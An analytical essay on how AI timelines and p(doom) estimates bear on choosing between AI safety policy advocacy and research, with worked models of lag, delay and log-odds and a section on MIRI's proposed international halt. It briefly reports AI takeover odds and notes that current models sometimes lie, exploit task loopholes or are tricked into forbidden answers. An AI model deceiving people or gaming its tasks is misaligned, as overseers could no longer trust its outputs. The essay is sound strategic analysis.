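# Short AI Timelines, High Existential Risk, and the Choice Between Policy Advocacy and Research

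## The choice between advocacy and research, and the two estimates behind it

People who work on AI safety try to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophes, including human extinction. Many of them expect transformative AI, meaning AI capable enough to change society radically, within a few years, and many think it may well end in disaster. They disagree about how to use the time before it arrives. Some want money and people to go into policy advocacy, which means getting governments and companies to adopt rules, while others think research will do more good.

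People who agree on AI timelines and existential risk can still disagree about whether to work on advocacy or research. Suppose two colleagues at a research institute both estimate a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and a 30% chance that it leads to extinction or something comparably permanent. One resigns to lobby legislators for a pause on the largest AI projects. The other stays and continues testing methods for keeping AI systems under human control. The lobbyist may doubt that companies racing to build AI would use anything he could discover by 2030. The researcher may doubt that any legislature will act by then, or may think that a pause gains little unless somebody uses it to make the systems safe.

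Public positions in November 2026 come close to this pair. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, starts from a median of perhaps early 2028 for superintelligence and concludes that nontechnical people, and plausibly many technical ones, should work to bring about a pause or an aggressive slowdown within six to twelve months. He would keep some people on technical safety in case superintelligence still comes soon. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, also calls for slowing down, probably immediately, but he spends most of his working time running the Alignment Research Center, which is looking for a theoretical fallback in case today's safety methods fail completely.

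### Technical research, policy research and policy advocacy

Technical research is work on making AI systems safe. It includes alignment (getting a system to do what its developers intend), interpretability (finding out what goes on inside it) and evaluation (measuring what it can do and how it behaves). The Alignment Research Center's fallback is an example.

Policy research is the study of which laws, rules or agreements would reduce the risk. The AI Futures Project, which published the widely read scenario *AI 2027* in 2025, spent part of 2026 on a policy plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, and a post about domestic regulation. For the plan, its staff rebuilt part of their forecasting model, and they can now use it to estimate how much cutting AI developers' computing power would slow progress.

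Policy advocacy is work to get such rules adopted through lobbying, drafting bills, briefing officials, campaigning, and public communication. Jurkovic's main governmental example is California, where he wants people to push for a law or an executive order imposing a pause or an aggressive slowdown. He also recommends "lab advocacy", which means persuading AI companies to slow down without government involvement. This counts as policy advocacy too, because the aim is still a rule that developers follow.

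Policy research counts as research in this comparison, though people often mistake it for advocacy because it concerns laws and the word "policy" covers both. A paper on the best licensing scheme for AI developers changes nothing until somebody persuades officials to adopt the scheme. A donor who groups a think tank's white papers with a lobbyist's salary will overestimate how much money advocacy already receives, and may decide that it needs no more. An engineer who leaves a safety team to write about treaty design has moved from one kind of research to another.

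Some technical research is close to policy work. Jurkovic wants outside researchers to measure AI progress, the automation of AI research, and AI companies' use of computing power, because a pause would require those measurements. The main users would be the people negotiating and enforcing the pause.

### Timelines

A person's timelines are a probability distribution over when transformative AI will arrive, including the possibility that it never does. In conversation, people mostly quote the median, the date by which they think arrival is as likely as not, but the median doesn't show how widely the probability is spread. Someone with a median of 2030 may put nearly all their probability between 2028 and 2033, while someone else with the same median may put 20% on next year and 30% on dates after 2050. A project that needs eight years to produce results is close to hopeless under the narrow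 distribution but quite reasonable under the wide one.

Forecasters also give dates for different events. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists several, including the arrival of a system with a particular capability, AI taking over AI research, the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, a visible AI takeover, and everyone's death. These events could be weeks or years apart.

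*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's newest forecasts for two milestones. A company has a Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly, when it would rather do its research with only its AIs than with only the world's best human researchers. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. The Superhuman AI Researcher is a narrower milestone than transformative AI, because one company could have it while the rest of society looks much as it did the year before.

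The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) partly by public criteria, which the AI Futures milestones lack. A commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panelists forecast when a majority of the panel will agree that such a system exists. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, instead uses AGI to mean the full range of human cognitive abilities. According to the Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026), he would test for it by training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity.

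His estimate has shortened quickly. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that he spoke of five to ten years in December 2025, around 2030 or sooner in May 2026, and two to three years in October. He has also acknowledged choosing some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take AI seriously, so such remarks may not all be pure forecasts.

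| Forecaster | Event | Estimate | Condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely during 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 | As above |
| thezvi, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | None stated |
| Jurkovic, November 2026 | Superintelligence | Median perhaps early 2028 | No intervention to slow development |
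| Hassabis, in Tom's Guide, October 2026 | Human-level AGI | 2028 or 2029 | None stated |
| Expert panel, Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | Median 2050; 25% by 2039, 75% by 2065 | It happens before 2100 (80% likely) |

The November forecasts followed a report by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities. Four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and concluded that AI development there was running very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Lifland and colleagues note that the METR researchers would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence before publication, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), so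 outsiders cannot check how well the data support the conclusion.

Even so, the AI Futures Project's forecasters shortened their timelines substantially. They read METR's figures as a 1.7-fold speed-up attributable to AI. Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up that large by November had been under 4% in their most aggressive model run. Eli Lifland's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. The group had already shortened its forecasts in the spring, when its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028 (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Anyone who had planned a three-year project to finish around Lifland's earlier median would now expect to finish it after the milestone.

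The expert panel's date of 2050 is more than twenty years later than these dates, and the definitions explain only part of the gap. The panel's definition excludes systems that a company keeps to itself or that cost too much to run. But Lifland and colleagues give roughly even odds before 2028 to an AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks, which is a more capable system than one that beats the 90th-percentile professional. So most of the gap is disagreement about the pace of progress. Some of it may also come from timing, since the panel answered half a year before METR's report. The panel's superforecasters, generalists with strong prediction records, gave a median of 2047, close to the experts' date.

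The panel's median of 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert gives an 80% chance. If we treat the group medians as one person's beliefs, which is only an approximation, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is 40% (half of 80%), and the unconditional median falls between 2050 and 2065. The same calculation gives a 20% chance by 2039, which is too high to ignore.

People disagree about which group deserves more trust. Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that superforecasters underestimated the last eighteen months of progress more than AI experts did. But Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data on real work inside OpenAI and Google show much slower progress than forecasts of short timelines imply.

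Two people can agree on the year AGI will arrive and still expect very different futures. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argued on the blog Planned Obsolescence that many people who worry little about extinction now have short AGI timelines too, but unlike those who worry more, they expect AI to change the physical world slowly afterwards. On the fast view, AI that automates its own research becomes vastly superhuman within months, and soon produces technology that would have taken human scientists centuries. On the sceptical view, the same milestone makes research and development modestly faster, or merely keeps it from stagnating. Cotra thinks this difference drives much of the disagreement over whether to slow AI down. The two colleagues at the institute should therefore check that the date they share refers to the same event, and that they expect the same consequences.

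The "no slowdown" condition matters to anyone weighing advocacy, because campaigners for a pause are trying to make it false. In August the AI Futures Project settled on forecasting what happens if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, after its authors noticed that they had not all been assuming the same thing. The 2027 date is therefore the one campaigners face if they fail to slow development.

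### P(doom)

P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. A percentage alone is nearly useless, because people's estimates cover different outcomes and periods, and assume different things about what everyone does in the meantime.

Christiano, for example, thinks the chance of an AI takeover would be about 50% if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He hopes for better odds than that, but considers the risk exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses. He puts the chance of a takeover at 10% within one year and close to 50% within three years if AI companies take no proactive steps (EconoTimes, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%*, 2026).

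In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), he also gave a one-in-three chance that, without any slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. This is a timeline estimate rather than a p(doom), since it covers only whether the capability exists. If his two one-year figures rest on the same assumptions, dividing his 10% chance of a takeover by one third implies a roughly 30% chance of a takeover within the year given that such a system exists. These figures are unusually high for so short a period. Mother Jones describes the consensus within the AI safety community as being that such extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months.

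A takeover is also different from extinction. In November, Lifland wrote that he feared humanity might lose control of its future within three to twelve months. In response, an OpenAI employee who posts as roon complained that some people use such phrases as a euphemism for everyone dying, while others mean something milder, like a gradual loss of influence. Under the definition above, even a terrible loss of control counts as doom only if it is permanent.

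Surveys of AI researchers at large give lower numbers. In 2023, AI Impacts, a research group, asked thousands of them about the chance of extinction or something like it, using four different wordings. The median answer was 5% on most wordings and 10% on one, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. Because the results were similar, the 5% is unlikely to be an accident of phrasing, but the answers are three years old and predate all the forecasts in the table.

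The survey's 5% and Christiano's 50% rest on different assumptions. The survey respondents estimated the overall risk, including whatever precautions they expected the world to take, while Christiano's estimate assumes the world takes hardly any. Someone who expected strong precautions, and expected them to work, could agree with both estimates. Some of the difference is surely real, but it doesn't show that Christiano is ten times as worried as the typical researcher.

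The choice between advocacy and research depends on where the next dollar or year of work would reduce the risk most, given estimates of when transformative AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. Two people can agree that the risk without further effort is 50% and still disagree about this. If one thinks a well-drafted law would lower it to 40% and a decade's worth of alignment research would lower it to 48%, and the other thinks the reverse, they would give a donor opposite advice.

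## How timelines and risk estimates enter the calculation

Timelines affect how likely a piece of work is to be ready before transformative AI arrives, and p(doom) affects how many percentage points of risk the work removes if it is ready. A few small models show how each estimate affects the choice between advocacy and research. The numbers in the worked examples are illustrative and don't describe any actual law or project.

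### Lag

Lag is the time between doing a piece of work and its first effect on the risk. Work with a lag of L years helps only if AI arrives more than L years from now, so its expected benefit is the probability of that multiplied by how much the work would reduce the risk in that case.

Suppose a donor gives AI a 25% chance of arriving within two years and a 50% chance of arriving within five, and spreads the probability evenly between those dates. She can fund one of three equally expensive projects. The first is technical research with a company's engineers, who would adopt the resulting safety practice within a year. The second is a campaign for a law that would take effect in three years. The third is alignment research that would produce something usable in five years. She then reads new evidence and raises the two probabilities to 50% and 75%.

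| Project | Lag | Chance of being ready in time, original timelines | Chance of being ready in time, shorter timelines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer practice | 1 year | 87.5% | 75% |
| Law | 3 years | 66.7% | 41.7% |
| Alignment research | 5 years | 50% | 25% |

If the law, the alignment research and the developer practice would all cut the risk equally once ready, the law is worth 1.33 times as much as the research on the original timelines and 1.67 times as much on the shorter ones. But its value relative to the developer practice falls from 0.76 to 0.56. Shorter timelines increase the relative value of faster work, so they favour advocacy over research only where the advocacy is quicker. Laws and research projects both vary a lot in how long they take.

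The effect is also smaller than it may look. The research became half as likely to be ready in time, but the law's advantage over it grew by only a quarter, because the law also became more likely to be late. If the donor had thought the research was three times as effective as the law, allowing for the chance that legislators vote the law down, she would still fund the research after reading the news.

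Lag matters much more when AI is almost certain to arrive before the slower option is ready. If the donor gave AI a 60% chance of arriving within three years and a 95% chance within five, the law would have a 40% chance of being ready in time and the alignment research 5%. The research would then have to be eight times as effective as the law to have the same expected benefit.

The benefits of early work can also fade before AI arrives. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single funder who divides money between research and influence over AI development. Influence includes personal connections as well as legislation. Cook and Corlouer assumed it fades by 25% a year, a half-life of about 2.8 years, partly because the companies a funder can influence may fall behind their rivals. They assumed research fades by about 3% a year.

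At those rates, 29% of the influence gained today would remain after five years, compared with 86% of the research. Long timelines therefore count against advocacy done now, even when it would easily be ready in time. The rates are rough guesses, and Cook admits spending only about five minutes on some of the model's inputs. Influence secured through a statute would also presumably last longer than influence that depends on a friendship with an executive.

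### Delay

The lag model takes AI's arrival date as given, but some policies are meant to postpone it. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo, the project's director, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that a delay would give society more time to prepare for superintelligence and solve the problems it poses.

On the donor's shorter timelines, the five-year alignment project has a 25% chance of being ready in time. If a policy delays AI by three years, the project will be ready in time as long as AI would otherwise have arrived after year two, since it will now arrive after year five. The chance of that is 50%, so the delay doubles the project's chance of being ready. On the donor's original timelines, the same delay raises the chance from 50% to 75%, which is also a gain of 25 percentage points but a smaller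 proportional increase.

The policy also takes time, and it doubles the project's chances only if it is in force within two years. If it takes three years, like the law in the table, it comes too late to stop AI that arrives during the third year, and the project's chance rises only to about 42%.

This makes delay and research complements, meaning each makes the other more valuable. Suppose the alignment project would cut the risk by 12 percentage points if it were ready in time. Its expected benefit is 3 points without the delay and 6 points with it. In this example, the delay therefore adds 3 points if somebody is doing the research and nothing if nobody is, although in reality it might give governments time to prepare in other ways. A donor who evaluates either one as if the other won't happen will undervalue it.

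The summary of a Kokotajlo interview in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a plan that would both lengthen the time available and shorten the research lag. Its first principle is to gain time by prohibiting rapid, automated AI research. Its second would speed up safety science by requiring companies to publish what goes on in their frontier training data centres, including their alignment techniques.

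Akash (2022), in *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time*, argued that delaying AI by one year gives the whole alignment field an extra year. If the field has 300 equally productive researchers, one who changes jobs and gives up a year of research breaks even by delaying AI by 1/300 of a year, or about 29 hours. If the field had 3,000 researchers, about three hours would be enough.

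Linch, a commenter on the post, made a rough estimate that favors research over buying time. He guessed that there were perhaps 300 alignment researchers and perhaps 30,000 people advancing AI capabilities. If one person can only cancel out the work of one person advancing capabilities, a year of effort delays AI by 1/30,000 of a year, or about 18 minutes, which makes buying time a hundred times less efficient than research. Both headcounts are old, and the one-for-one assumption is the weak point, since a law binds thousands of engineers at once. But the estimate is a useful check on the multiplier argument, because delaying the whole industry by even a day is hard. Buying time also isn't the same as advocacy, since many of the activities Akash proposed were technical research or outreach to technical researchers.

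A policy delay doesn't always help research. If the alignment researchers need more capable AI models for their experiments, and the policy postpones those models by three years too, their project takes eight years instead of five and the delay gains them nothing. A temporary delay may also leave the world worse off when it ends. *Plan A by AI 2040* discusses the worry that a race after an international deal collapsed would be faster and more dangerous than one without any deal. On this view, a shortage of computing power might otherwise have kept AI progress fairly slow, but resources built up during the pause would end that shortage. The post replies that speed may not be a major cause of the risk, and that it matters how much people have learned about alignment by then. If so, research is even more important during a delay that might collapse than during a secure one.

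In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) estimated the risk of an AI takeover in scenarios with different amounts of time for safety work. He put it at 7% with strong international cooperation and about ten years for that work, and at 75% with almost no dedicated effort. Time can't explain all of the difference, because a world that agreed to a ten-year slowdown would probably also spend more on safety and take fewer chances.

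Greenblatt nevertheless recommended concentrating on two middling plans. In one, a leading AI company uses a lead of two to nine months for safety work. In the other, a small team inside a company does what it can with limited computing power. An advocate has to weigh the large benefit of a ten-year delay against the chance of securing the delay. If an advocate's work raises the chance of a delay by one percentage point, and the delay would lower the risk from 75% to 7%, the work reduces the expected risk by 0.68 percentage points.

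Cook and Corlouer's model shows what happens when research and influence are only partly replaceable by each other. They combined the two into a measure called preparedness:

S = (γR^ρ + (1 − γ)I^ρ)^(1/ρ)

R is the stock of research, I is the stock of influence, γ is the weight on research, and ρ sets how easily one can substitute for the other. With the inputs used, the funder should divide spending roughly equally between research and influence. This held across all nine combinations of AI timelines and difficulty tested, though the best rate of spending ranged from about 35% of the endowment a year to about 5%.

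The split did depend on ρ, which sets how easily research and influence can substitute for each other. When they were perfect substitutes, nearly all the money went to research, which was cheaper. When they were very poor substitutes, the funder had to spend quickly on influence, because it was scarcer. The model has about 40 adjustable inputs, so the even split is weak evidence about what a donor should do now. The model also leaves out policies that delay AI. Cook and Corlouer expected including them to shift spending towards influence, but in 2022 they thought that funders had little ability to delay AI that was going to arrive soon.

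### Log-odds

A high p(doom) does not clearly favour either policy advocacy or research. Someone at 95% may feel that research is hopeless and only drastic laws can help, or that politics is hopeless and only a scientific breakthrough can. To test whether a high estimate favours one of them, we need a way to compare how much the same work achieves for people who start from different estimates.

The usual tool is log-odds, the natural logarithm of an outcome's odds, which are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A 20% risk has odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25, so its log-odds are about −1.4. A 50% risk has log-odds of zero. *Defence from extinction and log-odds* (2021) explains that the scale stretches out probabilities near zero and one, where a small difference in percentage points can matter a great deal.

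Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used this scale in his 2022 post "Death with Dignity". Ladish's *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* summarises two of the post's claims, that humanity is very likely doomed and that the right thing to do is to maximise the log-odds of its survival. Christiano replied under the post that he disagreed with most of its empirical claims but liked measuring work this way. He asked readers to suppose that his own estimate of doom was 20% and Yudkowsky's was 99%. A major research success on a problem they both thought important might then lower Christiano's estimate to 10% and Yudkowsky's to 98%.

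Christiano's probability of doom falls from 20% to 10%, while Yudkowsky's falls from 99% to 98%, so Christiano sees ten times as much progress in percentage points. But they see nearly the same progress in odds. Christiano's odds of doom fall from 1:4 to 1:9, a factor of 2.25, and Yudkowsky's fall from 99:1 to 49:1, a factor of about 2. They can therefore agree on how much the work helped while disagreeing about how high the risk was to begin with.

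An earlier Yudkowsky dialogue, MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, has a more extreme case. A security expert considers a badly run software project with odds of 1,000,000 to 1 against success. She supposes that good advice could improve the odds fivefold, to 200,000 to 1, but the chance of success still rounds to 0.0%. The same fivefold improvement in the odds would raise a 15% chance of success to about 47%.

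For small improvements there is a simple formula. If p is the risk and some work lowers its log-odds by a small amount d, the risk itself falls by about:

p × (1 − p) × d

Suppose a dollar spent on advocacy shifts the log-odds twice as much as a dollar spent on research. To keep the numbers readable, this example uses equal budgets large enough to shift the log-odds by 0.2 and 0.1 respectively.

| p(doom) | Reduction from advocacy (d = 0.2) | Reduction from research (d = 0.1) | Ratio |
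| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 3.2 points | 1.6 points | 2 |
| 50% | 5 points | 2.5 points | 2 |
| 99% | 0.2 points | 0.1 points | 2 |

The factor p × (1 − p) is the same for advocacy and research, so it cancels when we divide one risk reduction by the other. Advocacy reduces risk twice as much as research for both the person at 20% and the person at 99%. If the shifts were swapped, research would reduce risk twice as much for both. With larger shifts the ratio changes somewhat from row to row, but the work with the larger shift still reduces risk more in every row. A high p(doom) therefore does not by itself favour advocacy or research. It does affect whether to work on AI risk at all, since the same work reduces risk about 25 times as much for the person at 50% as for the person at 99%.

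With lag included, a project's value is roughly the chance that it is ready in time, multiplied by p × (1 − p) × d. Timelines still affect the comparison because the two projects may have different lags. P(doom) cancels out if the risk is the same whenever AI arrives, which many people doubt. Suppose that, on the donor's shorter timelines, the risk is 50% if AI arrives between years three and five and 20% if it arrives later. The law can affect the risk in both periods, while the alignment research can affect it only in the later one. For equal shifts, the law is then worth about twice as much as the research, compared with 1.67 times as much when only lag is considered.

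### Why the reasons for pessimism matter

The cancelling also assumes that advocacy and research act on a single quantity. Survival might instead require both that researchers find methods to keep AI under control and that companies use them. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* recommends comparing plans by how many such conditions each one depends on.

Two people with the same p(doom) can have reason to choose different work. Ana and Ben, for example, both put the chance of survival at 8%, a p(doom) of 92%, and both think survival requires that researchers find good methods and that companies use them. Ana thinks there is a 10% chance that researchers find good methods and an 80% chance that companies would use them, while Ben has the two numbers the other way around. Research acts on the first condition and advocacy on the second. For equal small shifts in the log-odds of the two conditions,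 research is worth 4.5 times as much as advocacy to Ana, and the reverse is true for Ben.

Which work a high p(doom) supports depends on why the estimate is high. The belief that companies are racing and will skip precautions is a reason to work on rules. The belief that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence is a reason to do research, unless the problem is so hard that research can't make much progress before AI arrives. In that case delay becomes more attractive, because it gives researchers more time. Two people can give the same percentage for these different reasons, so a donor can't tell from the percentage alone which of them to agree with.

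### Gambles

The formula for small shifts doesn't cover work that could make things much better or much worse. A confrontational campaign might win a treaty or turn a political party against AI safety for a decade. Probability follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve as log-odds change, nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle. Where someone thinks we are on that curve affects whether such gambles look worthwhile.

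Suppose the chance of success is 10%, and a campaign is equally likely to raise or lower its log-odds by 2. The chance would then rise to about 45% or fall to about 1.5%. The average is about 23%, more than double the starting figure, because the chance had much more room to rise than to fall. Starting from 90%, the same campaign would move the chance to about 98.5% or 55%, and the average would fall to about 77%.

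| Starting chance of success | If the gamble succeeds | If the gamble fails | Average | Chance of winning needed to break even |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 45% | 1.5% | 23% | 20% |
| 50% | 88% | 12% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 98.5% | 55% | 77% | 80% |

The last column shows that a pessimist should accept this gamble even if it is four times as likely to fail as to succeed, while an optimist should accept it only if it is at least four times as likely to succeed as to fail. They could therefore disagree about whether to run the campaign even if they agreed about everything it might do. P(doom) cancelled out in the comparison of small, steady improvements, but it affects the choice when one option is much riskier than the other.

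This doesn't make pessimism an argument for advocacy, because research can be a gamble too, as when a lab spends its whole budget on one unproven theory. Ladish prefers the image of a card player who looks for the few cards that could still win the game. His suggestions for AI include looking for alignment strategies that might work, exceptionally talented researchers, and governance strategies that would give us more time.

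A person who maximised expected log-odds would sometimes turn down gambles that raise humanity's chance of survival. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post compared a fixed 0.5% chance of survival with an even gamble between 0.1% and 1%. The gamble gives a 0.55% chance overall, so anyone who wants humanity to survive should take it. But its average log-odds correspond to a chance of only about 0.3%, so a person maximising log-odds would choose the fixed 0.5%. Log-odds are a good unit for measuring progress, but the goal is to maximise the probability of survival.

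Another reply in that discussion defended the rule as a guide to short-term choices by comparing it to managing a gambler's bankroll. A gambler who expects more good bets shouldn't risk bankruptcy on one that is only slightly favourable. The same can apply to AI safety. Suppose the 10% chance of success assumes no further safety work, and steady work over the coming years will add 4 to the log-odds. The chance of success then ends up at about 86% without the gamble, compared with an average of about 71% if the gamble is taken first.

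Before using p(doom) to justify a risky tactic, a pessimist should check what precautions the estimate assumes. Christiano's 50% estimate of takeover risk, for instance, assumes hardly any. Someone who expects substantial precautions should use the risk that remains after them, which may be too low to justify the tactic. If the estimate already accounts for all the work people are likely to do, the 23% calculation still holds.

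### Where we are on the curve

Yudkowsky thinks we are near the bottom of the curve, where even large improvements in the odds hardly change the percentage. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argued against this in his essay "Success without dignity". He put the chance of avoiding an AI takeover at more than 10% even if the organisations and research fields devoted to the problem barely grow and produce no surprising insights. He thinks simple measures might be enough with some luck, such as training AIs to point out the dangers of other AIs and testing systems intensively for hidden faults.

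Karnofsky concluded that people who think only a miracle can save us tend to value buying time for one and finding brilliant people who might produce it. If we are nearer the middle of the curve, he thought, many ordinary things help, including alignment research, safety standards, computer security, and a good reputation with regulators and the public. On his view, patient, unglamorous advocacy and research can both help, and there is less reason to gamble on either. At his lower bound of 10%, a small improvement in the log-odds changes the probability by about nine times as many percentage points as it does at 1%.

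A simple model gives some support for the logistic curve. In this model, success requires the quality of alignment research to exceed an unknown threshold T. That quality is an average m plus luck, which follows a logistic distribution, similar in shape to a bell curve. The log-odds of success are then (m − T), in suitable units. Raising m by one unit adds one to the log-odds wherever the threshold is, so an optimist and a pessimist should agree on the size of this increase.

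Nobody has measured how luck is distributed here, and a different distribution would give a different curve. But p(doom) still cancels if advocacy and research both raise the same m, because the slope of the curve is then the same for both, even if the curve isn't logistic. The gamble example depends more on the curve's shape. Any S-shaped curve makes some gambles attractive near the bottom, but the exact shape determines how attractive they are.

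The model is least reliable when p(doom) is an average over very different possibilities. Someone might put the chance of success at 10% because they see a 10% chance that alignment is easy, with success 99% likely, and a 90% chance that it is nearly impossible, with success 0.1% likely. The easy case is near the top of the curve and the hard case is near the bottom. The gamble that raised the average from 10% to 23% now loses about as much in the easy case as it gains in the hard one. The average stays at 10%, so a pessimist of this kind has no reason to take big risks.

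Karnofsky's argument has a similar weakness. He wrote that aligning roughly human-level AI might be easy or even trivial, but might also be fiendishly hard. If nearly all the probability were at those two extremes, extra work would achieve little, even if the overall odds were near 50%. His conclusion that extra effort is especially valuable requires a substantial chance that the problem is moderately hard, where effort can change the outcome.

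Those middling cases matter a great deal to pessimists too. Suppose someone is 90% confident that the risk is 99%, but gives a 10% chance to a moderate view that it is 50%. Her overall p(doom) is about 94%. If her work would shift the log-odds equally in both cases, about three quarters of its expected benefit comes from the moderate case, which she thinks is probably wrong. When choosing between advocacy and research, she should therefore mainly ask which would help more if the moderate view is right.

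## The case for advocacy first

People who prioritize advocacy over research rely on two arguments. MIRI argues that nobody will finish the necessary alignment research before companies build superintelligence, so governments have to stop companies from building it. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran an advocacy group in Washington, and the writer Michael Dickens argue that the AI safety field has far more researchers than advocates, so an extra person or dollar does more good in advocacy. If advocates came to outnumber researchers, Green-Lowe and Dickens's argument would fail, but MIRI's would be unaffected. Someone who is hopeful about alignment research can reject MIRI's argument and still think advocacy is understaffed.

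### Research that won't finish in time

MIRI worked on alignment for about two decades before changing its priorities. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, assuming that a more intelligent system would also be more moral. Yudkowsky decided this was completely wrong, and the institute turned to alignment around 2003. From 2013 it concentrated on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how goal-directed systems reason and choose, and in 2017 it began alignment projects that involved more engineering.

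In December 2020 Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, wrote that the push begun in 2017 had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan. In 2023 it moved policy and public communication ahead of research, a change it announced in January 2024. Its new goal was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understand such systems far better. If governments wouldn't agree to that yet, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project later.

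MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) gives two reasons for the change. Its staff had become more pessimistic that humanity would solve alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to stop. The pessimism came partly from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which impressed some staff more than they had expected. The hope came from how people outside the field reacted in 2023. Yudkowsky's article calling for a worldwide moratorium was the most-read page on TIME's website for a week. Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened a US Senate forum on AI by asking the guests for their p(doom).

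MIRI still thought policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but it considered every other plan it knew of even less likely to succeed. To answer this argument, a critic therefore has to show that research has better odds, not just that a global halt is improbable.

In the autumn of 2023, MIRI polled most of its researchers on when they expected AGI. The median answer was 9 years, or about 2032, and the mean was 14.6 years, pulled up by a single answer of 52 years. MIRI's later *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* says the institute would not be surprised if superintelligence arrived in two or five years, but would be surprised if it took more than twenty.

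A median of nine years isn't especially short compared with the forecasts the AI Futures Project published this November. MIRI's argument depends less on short timelines than on a very long research lag. In *Malo Bourgon Statement*, written for the Senate forum, MIRI's chief executive said that alignment was probably solvable in principle but might take several generations of research. If the lag is thirty years, research started now would come too late even by the Forecasting Research Institute panel's median date of 2050. But someone who expects superintelligence in 2028 and thinks a year of practical work would make it reasonably safe has no reason to accept MIRI's conclusion.

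MIRI's own failure is strong evidence of such a long lag for the approaches it tried, but weaker evidence for the rest of the field, which mostly tried other things. MIRI thinks that most of those approaches avoid the hardest parts of the problem. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, adds that developers haven't solved much easier problems. Users can still trick leading models into producing forbidden answers, and the models sometimes lie or exploit loopholes in their tasks despite their developers' best efforts. These problems suggest that developers have poor control over what their training produces, but they don't show whether the remaining work will take three years or fifty.

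MIRI hasn't given up on research altogether, but it thinks technical work probably won't succeed in time unless policy first gives the field longer. Soares and Yudkowsky go further, arguing that people shouldn't attempt alignment at humanity's current level of intelligence and should first find ways to enhance human cognition, for example by uploading minds to computers. If they're right, the halt would have to last long enough for scientists to develop a technology that doesn't exist yet, and most of today's alignment research would be of little use even with a long delay.

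### The halt MIRI proposes

Scher and colleagues drafted an agreement for MIRI under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop work towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. Its main limit is on the computing used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic. The coalition would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Some developers have already exceeded the upper limit. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about four times that much computing.

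Better algorithms could make models more capable without more computing power, so the agreement would also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. To check compliance, governments would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and monitor how their owners use them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

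The proposal is international because a halt in one country would not last. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused but enforced nothing elsewhere, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up. In Exame's *Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes* (2026), Soares argued that the two countries should treat advanced chips like nuclear weapons material, and that an agreement between them, presumably one they would enforce abroad, would be enough to hold back everybody else.

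Scher and colleagues also give a reason to start now. The longer governments wait, the more likely it is that chips will spread, more companies will be able to make them, and AI will speed up its own development. Any of these would make a halt harder to verify, so a campaign that succeeds in 2030 might win an agreement that no longer works, even if superintelligence hasn't arrived.

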